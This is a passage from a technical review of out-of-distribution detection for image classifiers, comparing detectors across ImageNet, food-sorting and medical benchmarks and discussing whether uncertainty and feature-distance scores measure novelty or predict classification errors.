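The table compares near-OOD AUROC in these two studies with Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results for the original ResNet-50. The food results are averages over the four tasks and two small networks, and the medical results over the three benchmarks.

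| Detector | ImageNet | Food sorting | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH (ASH-S for food) | 78.2 | 78.9 | 57.6 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 81.0 | 58.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 83.0 | 63.9 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 78.3 | 48.7 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 79.9 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 77.6 | 48.8 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 85.5 | 80.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 84.3 | 71.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 82.3 | 78.6 |

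The ImageNet ranking does not carry over to medical or food images. The three detectors that rank lowest on ImageNet are the best three on medical images and three of the best four on food. ASH, which ranks first on ImageNet, does worse than the plain softmax score on food and only slightly better on medical images.

GRAM, which isn't in the table, did best in the food tests, with an AUROC of 88% on near-OOD images and 94% on far-OOD ones. But in the almond task, at the threshold that accepts 95% of almonds, it wrongly accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. A sorting plant can rarely tolerate throwing away 5% of its good product, so Krumpl and colleagues also used a threshold that accepts 99% of ID images. There, GRAM accepted 55% of near-OOD images on average, compared with 36% at the 95% threshold.

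Pretraining changed the results as much as the choice of detector did. On the almond task, ViM's near-OOD AUROC was 62% with a small ConvNeXt trained from scratch and 93% with the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet, while GRAM's rose only from 91% to 94%.

### Why the ranking changes

Both studies suggest that controlled images produce features that separate the classes more clearly, which favours detectors based on distances. Krumpl and colleagues measured the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class, and got a ratio of 3.7 for the foods and 1.3 for ImageNet. But the 3.7 comes from the task with 324 foods, where the ranking of detectors was most like ImageNet's. On that task, three methods that do well on ImageNet (ASH, ReAct and the similar DICE) overtook ViM, nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance, although GRAM still led. Class separation therefore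 can't be the whole explanation for the difference in rankings.

The number of classes may matter more. The medical classifiers have between two and about a dozen classes, as do two of the four food tasks. But more classes don't always favour scores based on logits. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that these scores became less competitive on the VGG-13 as the number of classes grew.

For medical images, part of the change in ranking comes from what the benchmark counts as OOD. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to notice a different scanner or type of scan, because hospitals often have too little data to train a classifier that handles such changes. Their near-OOD images include CT scans of the patients whose MRI scans supplied the ID data. Responding to covariate shift therefore helps a detector on this benchmark, though it can be a fault on ImageNet. The food tests don't have this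 problem, and the ranking changed there too.

The softmax score failed on surgical images because the classifier was overconfident about unfamiliar objects, as the pet classifier was when it labelled the aeroplane a dog. The surgical classifier gave its "grasper" predictions an average probability of 79% on ID images, but 94% on images of robotic instruments that were not in its training data. Far-OOD images were also sometimes harder to detect than near-OOD ones. On the surgical benchmark, ViM's AUROC was 81% for near-OOD images but only 55% for far-OOD images, which came from eye surgery and from inside the bowel.

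The best detector overall on medical images was a version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines distances from many layers, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 96%. It learns the weight of each layer from ID and OOD validation images. Gutbrod and colleagues took these OOD images from the same near-OOD datasets they used for testing, a practice that Lee and Kang found to inflate results. Tuning on those datasets can't fully explain the detector's performance, since it also scored 98.5% or more on all three groups of far-OOD images, which weren't used for tuning. But Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading, because it seems to rely heavily on covariate shift. In the tissue benchmark, it separated a different cancer almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory also changed, but did much worse when only the type of cancer changed.

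### What would settle the question

To test directly whether results carry over, researchers could fix a set of detectors and their constants, publish a predicted ranking, and then score the detectors on OOD datasets and networks that weren't used to develop them. If the predicted and observed rankings agreed across several domains, a benchmark score would be good evidence of how well a detector works on untested inputs. Existing studies cover only parts of this test. Krumpl and colleagues varied the training but concentrated on one architecture, and Gutbrod and colleagues used one network for each medical benchmark. Neither the food tests nor the medical tests included Mahalanobis++ or VarRatio, so we can't tell from them whether these two detectors' good results across many ImageNet networks extend to food or medical images.

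The test would need to report the worst results as well as the averages, because a user has only one network. In Lee and Kang's experiments, the energy score's AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% across 11 ImageNet networks. The test would also need new classes photographed in the same way as the known ones, as in the food dataset, to show whether a change in ranking comes from the domain or from covariate shift.

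A developer with a single system can test candidate detectors on its network to find out which works best there. For example, a sorting company could tune the detectors on images of glass and stones, test them on images of wood pellets and cigarette butts, and then swap the groups. The result would still depend on how well these objects represent what later passes through the machine.

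## Whether uncertainty and feature distance measure novelty

A detector could do well on many datasets and networks while measuring something that only tends to accompany novelty, and it would fail whenever one occurs without the other. Li and colleagues argue that this is true of every detector built on a classifier trained only on ID images, and they call the approach "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". A logit score measures the classifier's uncertainty about which known class to choose, and a feature score measures how far the image's features are from those of the training images. Neither determines whether the image came from a different source.

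They claim only that nothing in training requires a classifier to learn the features the task needs, not that the task is especially hard. When they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks, with the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. They see a different conflict for covariate shift, because designers choose architectures and training images that keep a classifier's predictions the same when an object moves or the style changes. It is therefore odd to look for signs of such a change in those predictions.

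Li and colleagues are right that uncertainty and feature distance are different quantities from novelty, but these scores can still help detect it. Whether the objection matters in practice depends on how often the scores are high for familiar inputs or low for novel ones, and on whether a better score could reduce these errors.

### Overlapping features and distracting features

If new classes have the same features as known ones, no feature score can detect them. To estimate how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and tested it on images it hadn't seen. A real detector has no OOD features to learn from, so they treat this "oracle" as a stand-in for the best possible feature score and call what it misses *irreducible error*.

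On difficult datasets such as ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly, and separation improved only slowly with network size. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest of the twelve networks compared, the irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%, which means the oracle's AUROC was below 95%.

"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is linear. Suppose ID images have values between −1 and 1 on some feature, and OOD images have values near −3 or 3. A linear rule would do no better than chance, while distance from zero would separate the groups perfectly. The error also applies to only one layer of one network. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detector on EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD without any oracle, although that network had trained on the classes concerned.

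Real detectors usually fall well short of the oracle, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to features unrelated to the difference between ID and OOD images. A simplified calculation shows how these features hurt detection. Suppose a squared Mahalanobis distance adds up 1,000 independent directions, each contributing 1 on average for an ID image. The ID distances are then about 1,000, plus or minus 45. An OOD image that lies five standard deviations away in a single direction gets an extra 25, which is less than the ordinary variation, so the AUROC is only about 65%. If the detector used just 32 directions, including the right one, the ID distances would be about 32, plus or minus 8, and the AUROC would be about 95%.

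Li and colleagues tested this by pooling the ID and OOD features and finding the directions in which they varied most. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant features using ID data alone, but on the transformers they did only slightly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, or did worse.

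The useful directions also differ between OOD datasets. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of textures and wildlife photographs considerably worse. In Lee and Kang's later hold-out tests, linear rules fitted to one set of OOD data similarly lost much of their advantage on another. So the 10 points show how much information the features contain, but a developer who doesn't know which OOD data to expect can't count on gaining them.

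### Ambiguous familiar images and confident unfamiliar ones

Logit scores fail in two further ways, because an image can be ambiguous without being new, or new without seeming ambiguous.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with a laptop on it, but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the images with more than one valid label. The classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, and logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. A novelty detector should accept these images because they come from the same source as the training data.

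They illustrate the opposite failure with the "striped" images in Textures. ImageNet classifiers were as confident about these as about ID images, and every logit score they tried performed close to chance. Stripes may be a strong cue for some known classes, such as zebras. This example shows that a failure can affect an entire class, but it doesn't show how common such failures are, since "striped" is one of 47 kinds of texture in the dataset and the scores do much better on the dataset as a whole.

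A broader test covered 14 networks and three OOD datasets. At the usual threshold, the softmax score accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy scores each accepted more than 60%. These are the simplest detectors, and Müller and Hein's length correction has since produced much lower rates on similar datasets. The high rates therefore reflect the limits of logit scores more than those of post-hoc detection in general.

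Li and colleagues found the same problem in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96% accurate on its own test data, but a detector based on its scores accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83–88% of pairs from a question-answering dataset. But accepting the caption pairs may well be right, because they have the same three possible labels as the training pairs.

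Since the two kinds of score fail in different ways, combining them might help. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum beat both scores for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, didn't consistently beat the separate scores either. No combination can help where ID and OOD images share the same features.

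### The argument from unlimited data

Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that epistemic uncertainty is not the same as novelty. Epistemic uncertainty seems to avoid confusing ambiguity with novelty, because it measures disagreement among models instead of doubt about the label. But as the ID training data grow without limit, the posterior distribution shrinks until it allows only one setting of the weights. The model then has no epistemic uncertainty about any image, including one of an aeroplane, even though the pet classifier's training data contain no aeroplanes.

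They illustrate this *posterior collapse* with a Bayesian last layer that classifies aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the fixed features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They estimated the posterior with a Laplace approximation. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary layer with a single set of weights. They conclude that Bayesian methods become worse detectors as ID data accumulate.

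The thought experiment shows that the two quantities differ. The claim that detection must get worse is harder to defend, for three reasons.

The first is that a detector needs only the right ranking, and a ranking can survive while every score shrinks towards zero. In a linear last layer with n training images, the variance of a logit falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Suppose it is 100/n for a dark photograph of a pet and 900/n for an aeroplane. With two classes and a small variance v, the mutual information is approximately

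I ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · v

where p is the probability of "dog". If p is 50% for the pet and 95% for the aeroplane, the mutual information with 10,000 training images is 0.0013 for the pet and 0.0021 for the aeroplane. With a million images, both values are a hundred times smaller, but the aeroplane still scores higher. Li and colleagues' illustration plots a different score, the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction. That score has to approach the ordinary network's as the posterior narrows, because the remaining variance hardly changes the average. It doesn't show what would happen to a detector that used the mutual information alone.

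The second reason is that ID data can leave part of the model undetermined, however many images there are. Suppose a feature responds only to wings and is exactly zero for every cat and dog. The training labels contain no information about its weight, which keeps its prior variance of, say, 1. If an aeroplane image has a value of 3 on this feature, its logit variance is at least 3² × 1 = 9, even after training on infinitely many cats and dogs.

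Real features are seldom exactly zero, so the amount of data also matters. If each pet image has a tiny value on the wing feature, it might add 0.00001 to the *precision* (one divided by the variance) of that feature's weight. After 10,000 images, the variance has fallen only from 1 to 0.91. After a million, it is 0.09, and most of the uncertainty that would have flagged the aeroplane is gone. Collapse is therefore easy to produce in a linear layer on fixed features, because ordinary variation among the training images constrains nearly every weight.

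The third reason is the prior. A Gaussian process with the kernel exp(−d/l), where d is the distance between two inputs and l a length scale, can fit any finite set of noise-free training values. In one dimension, with a prior variance of 1, its variance at a distance d beyond the last training input is

1 − e^(−2d/l)

This is 0.86 at a distance of l, whether there are ten training inputs or ten million. The RBF kernel can also fit any finite set of values, and with finite data its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. But the functions it allows are so smooth that their exact values on a short interval determine them everywhere, so unlimited data from that interval would remove all the uncertainty, however far away the aeroplane was. To prevent collapse, a prior must therefore be flexible and also let the function change beyond the data in ways that the data don't determine.

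D'Angelo and Henning's example with two possible functions shows that the uncertainty can also vanish after only a few images. Large networks seem to lie between these extremes. Even with a training set as large as ImageNet's, deep ensembles detect far-OOD images somewhat better than a single network. This is weak evidence about posteriors, because ensemble members differ partly in their random starting weights and training order, and those differences needn't disappear with more data.

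Hofman and colleagues give one example, on simple data, in which epistemic uncertainty did track novelty as intended. They ran a set of decision trees on a stream of data whose inputs changed abruptly. Epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and then fell as the trees learned about the new region, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the new labels were noisy.

None of this helps when an aeroplane image has the same features as a typical dog image. Feature overlap is a more serious objection to the fourth view than posterior collapse, because it can occur even with limited data.

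### Replies to the criticism

Löhr and colleagues respond directly to Li and colleagues. They don't claim to resolve the problem, but point out that their credal sets widen when an image's features are unlike those of the training images, so the width doesn't depend on disagreement among models. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, their method reached an AUROC of 93.1% on CIFAR-100 and 98.0% on house numbers, compared with 91.8% and 97.1% for the credal wrapper, which uses an ensemble. They also tested a blood cell classifier on increasingly corrupted images. As its accuracy fell, their credal sets grew much wider, while those of the other credal methods barely changed.

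The reply answers the objection about disagreement, but it does so by asking whether the features are unusual instead of whether the models disagree. Li and colleagues consider both questions wrong, though the results suggest that asking about the features is better.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls its findings complementary. It identifies a benchmark whose OOD set included a class that the model had trained on. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, which means it usually ranked the OOD images as more familiar than the ID ones. That ranking was reasonable for the misplaced class, since the model had trained on it. Correcting the error raised the AUROC to 91.1%, so some of what looks like a failure to measure novelty can be an error in the benchmark. The paper also reports a gap between an oracle and detectors without access to OOD data. It cites Li and colleagues' finding that a less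 accurate covariance matrix can improve detection as independent support for its analysis.

### Different measures for different tasks

Some measures of uncertainty may be better substitutes for a measure of novelty than others, even if none of them measures novelty itself. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) take up a suggestion by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) that different tasks may need different measures.

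Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be defined from a loss, which is a penalty for a prediction given the true class. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the models' averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if we knew which model was right, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. With the log loss, total and aleatoric uncertainty are the usual entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information. With the Brier loss, which squares the errors in the probabilities, epistemic uncertainty is the average squared distance between the models' predictions and their mean. The zero-one loss counts only whether the top class is right, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero whenever all the models choose the same class.

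The table shows the three epistemic measures for pairs of models that classify cats and dogs.

| Probability of "dog" from the two models | Log loss (mutual information) | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50.1% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 99.9%, 90% | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 90%, 30% | 0.205 | 0.180 | 0.200 |

The first two pairs differ by the same 9.9 points, but mutual information is almost seven times as large for the pair near certainty. As the probability of the other class rises from 90% to 99.9%, the probability of "cat" falls a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, and the log loss is sensitive to such ratios.

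Hofman and his co-authors trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used each measure to detect CIFAR-100, scenes and house numbers. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three OOD datasets.

| Source of the models | Log loss (mutual information) | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.4 | 82.7 | 70.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 86.3 | 85.5 | 76.5 |
| Laplace approximation | 85.8 | 84.7 | 82.0 |

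Mutual information came first in every test, but it beat the Brier measure by only about a point. The zero-one measure probably does badly because many unfamiliar images get the same top class from every model, so it can't distinguish them from familiar ones.

These results rank three measures of epistemic uncertainty but don't show that any of them beats a simpler score. In the *probly* benchmark, a single ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 87% on near-OOD images and 91% on far-OOD ones. The training differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think mutual information is especially good at detecting novelty. Hofman and colleagues warn that mutual information's lead may depend on the kind of shift, and cite Li and colleagues' criticism. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also warns against treating mutual information, or its own class-by-class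 version, as a universally reliable OOD detector.

Total uncertainty, computed with the loss the user cares about, is the best measure for rejecting likely errors. Hofman and his co-authors prove that the average loss over all rejection levels is lowest when the system accepts predictions in order of expected loss, lowest first, and total uncertainty is the model's estimate of that loss. Suppose one prediction gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. If the probabilities are right, the first prediction is wrong 50% of the time and the second 40%, so a user who wants few errors should reject the first. A system that ranks predictions by entropy would reject the second instead, because its entropy is higher (0.95 against 0.69).

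Results from a random forest that classified forest cover from map data agreed with the theory, and the choice of measure mattered most when the loss was the error rate. The choice may matter much less for some image classifiers. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, notes that all three measures of total uncertainty give the same ranking when only two classes are plausible. On CIFAR-10, most of the uncertainty is between a few classes, so the measures may barely differ.

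The *probly* benchmark shows that the choice of method also depends on the task. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues averaged the accuracy on accepted images over all rejection rates. The single network reached 92.7% and a deep ensemble 93.5%. The Laplace approximation reached 91.6%, although it beat the single network by four points at detecting far-OOD images. A Bayesian network with a distribution for every weight reached 93.0% but was three points worse than the single network at detecting near-OOD images.

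Evidential networks were also worse than the single network at rejecting errors, as they had been at detecting OOD images. The standard version reached 90.7% and PostNet 87.9%. A network that measured ambiguity instead of novelty should still be good at finding errors, so these results suggest that evidential networks measure neither very well, at least with the training used here.

### Whether the two uncertainties come apart

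Mutual information is only partly separate from the label's ambiguity, although the case for using it depends on that separation. In the approximation I ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · v, where p is the probability and v is the variance in the logit, the same variance gives about five times as much mutual information when p is 50% as when it is 95%. This makes sense for a measure of how much we would learn about the *label* by finding out which model is right. It is a drawback in a detector, because an unfamiliar image that the models confidently misclassify gets a low score partly because of that confidence.

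For an image from a new class, the model's aleatoric uncertainty has no true value to be compared with. A dark photograph of a pet has some true chance of showing a cat, but no split between "cat" and "dog" is correct for a photograph of an aeroplane.

*Active learning*, in which a model chooses which examples people should label next, offers an indirect check. In the *probly* benchmark, choosing by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing by epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and consistently better on tabular data. This is surprising because epistemic uncertainty is by definition the part that more data would reduce. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. They add that the estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be at fault, rather than the principle of choosing by it.

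A single uncertainty score also does not show which classes the models disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* describes two errors in a grading task where the true grade was 3. The model predicted grade 0 in one case, which the paper calls a catastrophic miss, and grade 2 in the other. The mutual information was almost the same, at 0.024 and 0.027, although the disagreement involved different classes.

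### Experiments that could decide it

The claim about posterior collapse is the easiest to test. Researchers could train the same networks from scratch on 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet, keep the classes and the OOD images fixed, and record the AUROC of mutual information, total uncertainty and feature distance separately. If Li and colleagues' argument holds in practice as well as in principle, mutual information should become a worse detector as the training set grows. Comparing ensembles with more exact posteriors on small networks would show whether ensembles remain uncertain because of their random starting weights.

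Researchers could test whether a score measures novelty and not only label ambiguity by comparing equally ambiguous images. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, which show how ambiguous the image is to people. New classes have no such labels, but researchers could pair each OOD image with an ID image that gets the same probabilities from the classifier, then check whether the score separates the two. Any score computed only from those probabilities must fail this test. Mutual information and feature distance could pass it, and the amount by which their AUROC exceeded 50% would show how much information they add.

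Measuring the limit set by the features requires a better oracle. A flexible classifier with access to every layer, trained on many kinds of OOD image and tested on kinds absent from its training data, would show how much of the "irreducible" error comes from using a linear rule on the last layer. The networks should also not be pretrained on the test classes, because otherwise a low error could simply reflect earlier training on the supposedly new classes.

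## Whether flagged inputs cause errors

A perfect OOD detector can reject correct classifications and accept wrong ones. In Guérin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the classifier is correct on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of images at twice the normal brightness. Suppose a system receives 1,000 of each, and the brighter images count as OOD. A perfect detector flags all the brighter images and nothing else. The classifier is wrong on only 196 of the 1,000 flagged images, and the detector accepts the 63 ordinary images that are misclassified.

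The result depends heavily on what the second thousand images are.

| Second thousand images | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 2 | 196 | 804 | 76% |
| Brightness × 3 | 448 | 552 | 88% |
| Brightness × 4 | 621 | 379 | 91% |
| New classes | 1,000 | 0 | 94% |

The detector's AUROC for OOD detection is 100% in every row, whether the classifier would have been right on four in five flagged inputs or wrong on all of them.

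Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that would link OOD status to errors, in which a set of images counts as OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user chooses. With a limit of 80%, images at double brightness would barely remain ID, and images at triple brightness would be OOD. This definition is clear, but it applies only to whole sets. A team could use it to detect that a classifier in use is getting worse, but not to decide which images to reject.

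### Perfect and real detectors in 54 tests

Guérin and colleagues repeated the perfect-detector test on a larger scale. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID datasets and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated ID test images, and three contained adversarial images. They tested each pairing with a DenseNet and a ResNet, which gave 54 combinations.

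Even with new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors. Under covariate shift and adversarial attack, it missed a larger share and flagged many images that the network had classified correctly.

They then compared six real detectors on the same 54 combinations: the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, each of these with ReAct's clipping, the Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features. For each pair of detectors, they tested statistically whether one did consistently better. The results differed between catching OOD images and catching errors. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out in the same way at catching OOD images. ReAct's benefit was also clearer for catching errors.

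This shows that an OOD ranking can mislead someone who wants to catch errors. The test only identifies consistent winners, so it doesn't measure how many more errors they would miss by relying on that ranking. Five of the six detectors used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labels, so these detectors would probably do worse in practice.

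### Softmax confidence across many causes of error

Jaeger and colleagues built a broader benchmark, *FD-Shifts*, to compare methods from communities that had rarely tested against one another. It covers six ID datasets, including photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON-17). The test images fall into four groups:

- ordinary test images;
- unfamiliar sub-classes of known classes, such as an ape of a new species;
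- images with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C;
- new classes, some similar to the known ones and some very different.

The methods include the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis distance, several scores from Monte Carlo dropout, and ConfidNet. Two others, DeVries and Taylor's method and Deep Gamblers, also learn a confidence score during training. Deep Gamblers treats classification as a bet that the network can decline. Jaeger and colleagues used small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

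The table gives results for the transformer with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. The figures are AURCs written as percentages, so lower is better.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unfamiliar sub-classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
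| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The last three rows have much higher figures because every image from a new class counts as an error. The Mahalanobis distance does better on two of these three rows but worse on every other row. On unfamiliar sub-classes, it lets through more than twice as many errors.

The same pattern appeared across the benchmark. A softmax score, either from one pass through the network or averaged over dropout samples, was best or close to best on every group except new classes. Scores designed for OOD detection did best on new classes that were very different from the training classes, but lost most of that advantage on similar ones.

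This is probably because most of these tests include errors in which the network confuses two known classes. The softmax probability falls when the network gives substantial probability to both classes, so it responds to such errors. A feature distance may not, because a picture that could be either of two animals can lie close to the training images of both. The softmax probability has no such advantage on images from new classes, which the network may label with confidence. So it came out best overall partly because new classes were only one of several causes of error in the benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues consider the other causes more realistic, which is plausible for most uses but depends on the images a system's users submit.

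The methods that learn a confidence score were inconsistent. On ordinary wildlife photographs, the AURC was 6.2% for the softmax, 9.6% for DeVries and Taylor's method, 10.1% for Deep Gamblers and 14.3% for ConfidNet. On ordinary tissue images, Deep Gamblers beat the softmax by 0.4% to 1.0%, but on shifted tissue images it was much worse, at 21.8% against 14.3%. Results on the tissue images varied a lot between training runs. Training with the Deep Gamblers loss sometimes helped even when its own score didn't. Combining it with dropout and the softmax gave the best result on ordinary images for three of the six datasets with the convolutional networks.

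Changing the classifier could matter far more than changing the score. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the convolutional network had an AURC of 7.0% with the softmax and 6.6% with the best alternative score. Switching to the transformer cut the AURC to 1.4%. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to its higher accuracy, because its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only about as well as the convolutional network's did.

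The benchmark results also gave little support to the idea that different measures of uncertainty suit different tasks. If that were so, mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, should compare better on new classes, and expected entropy, which measures ambiguity, should compare better on ordinary images. Expected entropy was generally better on ordinary images, as predicted, but mutual information didn't do better under distribution shift. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and house numbers as the new classes, expected entropy still did better, giving the convolutional network an AURC of 42.9%, compared with 45.3% for mutual information.

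### A rounding error in the baseline

Earlier comparisons may have underrated the softmax because standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds scores very close to 1 up to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. Gaps of 18 and 25 get the same score, even though the second prediction is far more confident.

Jaeger and colleagues noticed the rounding problem when they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space and the softmax results got much worse. They then found that 32-bit numbers were also too coarse for the transformer, which is often extremely confident. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of its predictions. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit. On BREEDS, which uses ImageNet photographs, the gap was more than five points.

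Using 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature before applying the softmax fixes the problem. Scores that don't use the softmax, such as the maximum logit, avoid it. A comparison that uses 32-bit probabilities from a very accurate transformer can therefore make those scores look better than softmax-based scores for a reason unrelated to novelty or errors.

### Medical images

Medical images are a useful check on these results because hospitals often use new scanners and see unusual forms of a disease. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* cites *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* by Bernhardt and colleagues (2022), along with Jaeger and colleagues' work, as evidence that improving OOD detection doesn't necessarily improve failure detection.

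Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise a later study, *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* by Bungert and colleagues (2023). It used skin photographs, chest X-rays, fluorescence microscopy and CT scans of lung nodules, and tested shifts such as added noise, images from a different source and unseen forms of a disease. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat the softmax. Averaging the softmax over dropout samples worked best on average, but the best score varied with the dataset and the shift. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that the study relied mainly on AURC, which may have hidden some differences between scores.

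These findings are compatible with Gutbrod and colleagues' medical benchmarks, where the softmax was close to chance on near-OOD images. Those benchmarks measured how well a score detects images that come from a different source or show something new. A score that misses a change of scanner can still be good at flagging doubtful diagnoses.

### How misclassified images distort the rankings

Ordinary OOD tests count every ID image as one the detector should accept, even if the classifier gets it wrong. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, measured how much this affects the results by testing a ResNet-50 on four common OOD datasets, first with all ImageNet validation images as ID and then with only the correctly classified ones. The softmax's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's in the first test but 16.6 points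 better in the second.

A reversal this large is possible because of how FPR95 sets the threshold. A ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of the validation images correctly and 24% incorrectly. To accept 95% of the images, a detector must accept at least 19 of those 24 percentage points, or nearly four-fifths of the errors, even if it accepts every correctly classified image. The softmax gives many errors low scores, so its threshold must be low, and many OOD images then pass too. This worsens the softmax's result in an OOD test, although low scores for errors are useful for preventing mistakes.

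Zhu and colleagues proposed a different test. They set the detector's threshold to accept 99% or 95% of the training images that the classifier gets right. They then measure the *detection error rate*, which is the share of new images on which the detector rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one. Suppose the classifier gets 700 of 1,000 new images right, and the detector rejects 50 of these and accepts 180 of the 300 wrong answers. Its detection error rate is (50 + 180) / 1,000, or 23%. Accepting every answer would give 30%.

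They applied this test to nine detectors and 45 classifiers, using four datasets with new classes and four with known ones: ImageNet's validation images, a new sample of similar photographs, corrupted images and artistic renditions. No detector consistently beat the softmax by a significant margin. At the 99% threshold, the softmax had the lowest average error rate on VGG19, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2. On VGG19 it beat ReAct by 1.9 points and ViM by 36.5. On the transformer Swin-B, ViM did best, beating the softmax by only 0.14 points.

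This test sets the threshold without any test images, as a real user must. Its averages are harder to interpret because half of the datasets contain only new classes, a mixture few systems would receive. The measure also gives equal weight to rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one, which wouldn't suit a hospital.

### Why the maximum logit seems to improve

Yang and colleagues found the same conflict with ImageNet-OOD, their dataset of new classes in ImageNet's style. They tested each detector on detecting new classes and then on detecting errors, which means separating the classifier's right answers from both its wrong answers and the new classes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. All the tests include ImageNet-OOD, and the last two tests replace ordinary ImageNet photographs with shifted images of known classes.

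| Detector | New classes | Errors, ordinary photographs | Errors, corrupted images | Errors, artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 76.1 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 | 75.5 | 66.4 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| ASH-B | 79.5 | 81.0 | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 65.9 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
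| ReAct | 63.4 | 65.7 | 60.2 | 47.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 55.0 | 51.9 | 52.7 |

The maximum logit does 0.7 points better than the softmax on new classes but 2.8 points worse on errors. This reversal is odd because both tests use the same new-class images, which a detector should reject in both. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked these images almost identically, and that the softmax ranked correctly classified ImageNet photographs slightly higher than the maximum logit did. The maximum logit's only advantage came from ranking *misclassified* ImageNet photographs higher.

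A small calculation shows how this can improve an OOD result. The AUROC for new classes is an average over ID images, so it is a weighted average of the AUROC for images the classifier gets right and the AUROC for those it gets wrong. Suppose the classifier is 75% accurate and the two scores give these invented figures.

| Score | Right answers against new classes | Wrong answers against new classes | Overall AUROC |
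|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 55 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 60 | 80.6 |

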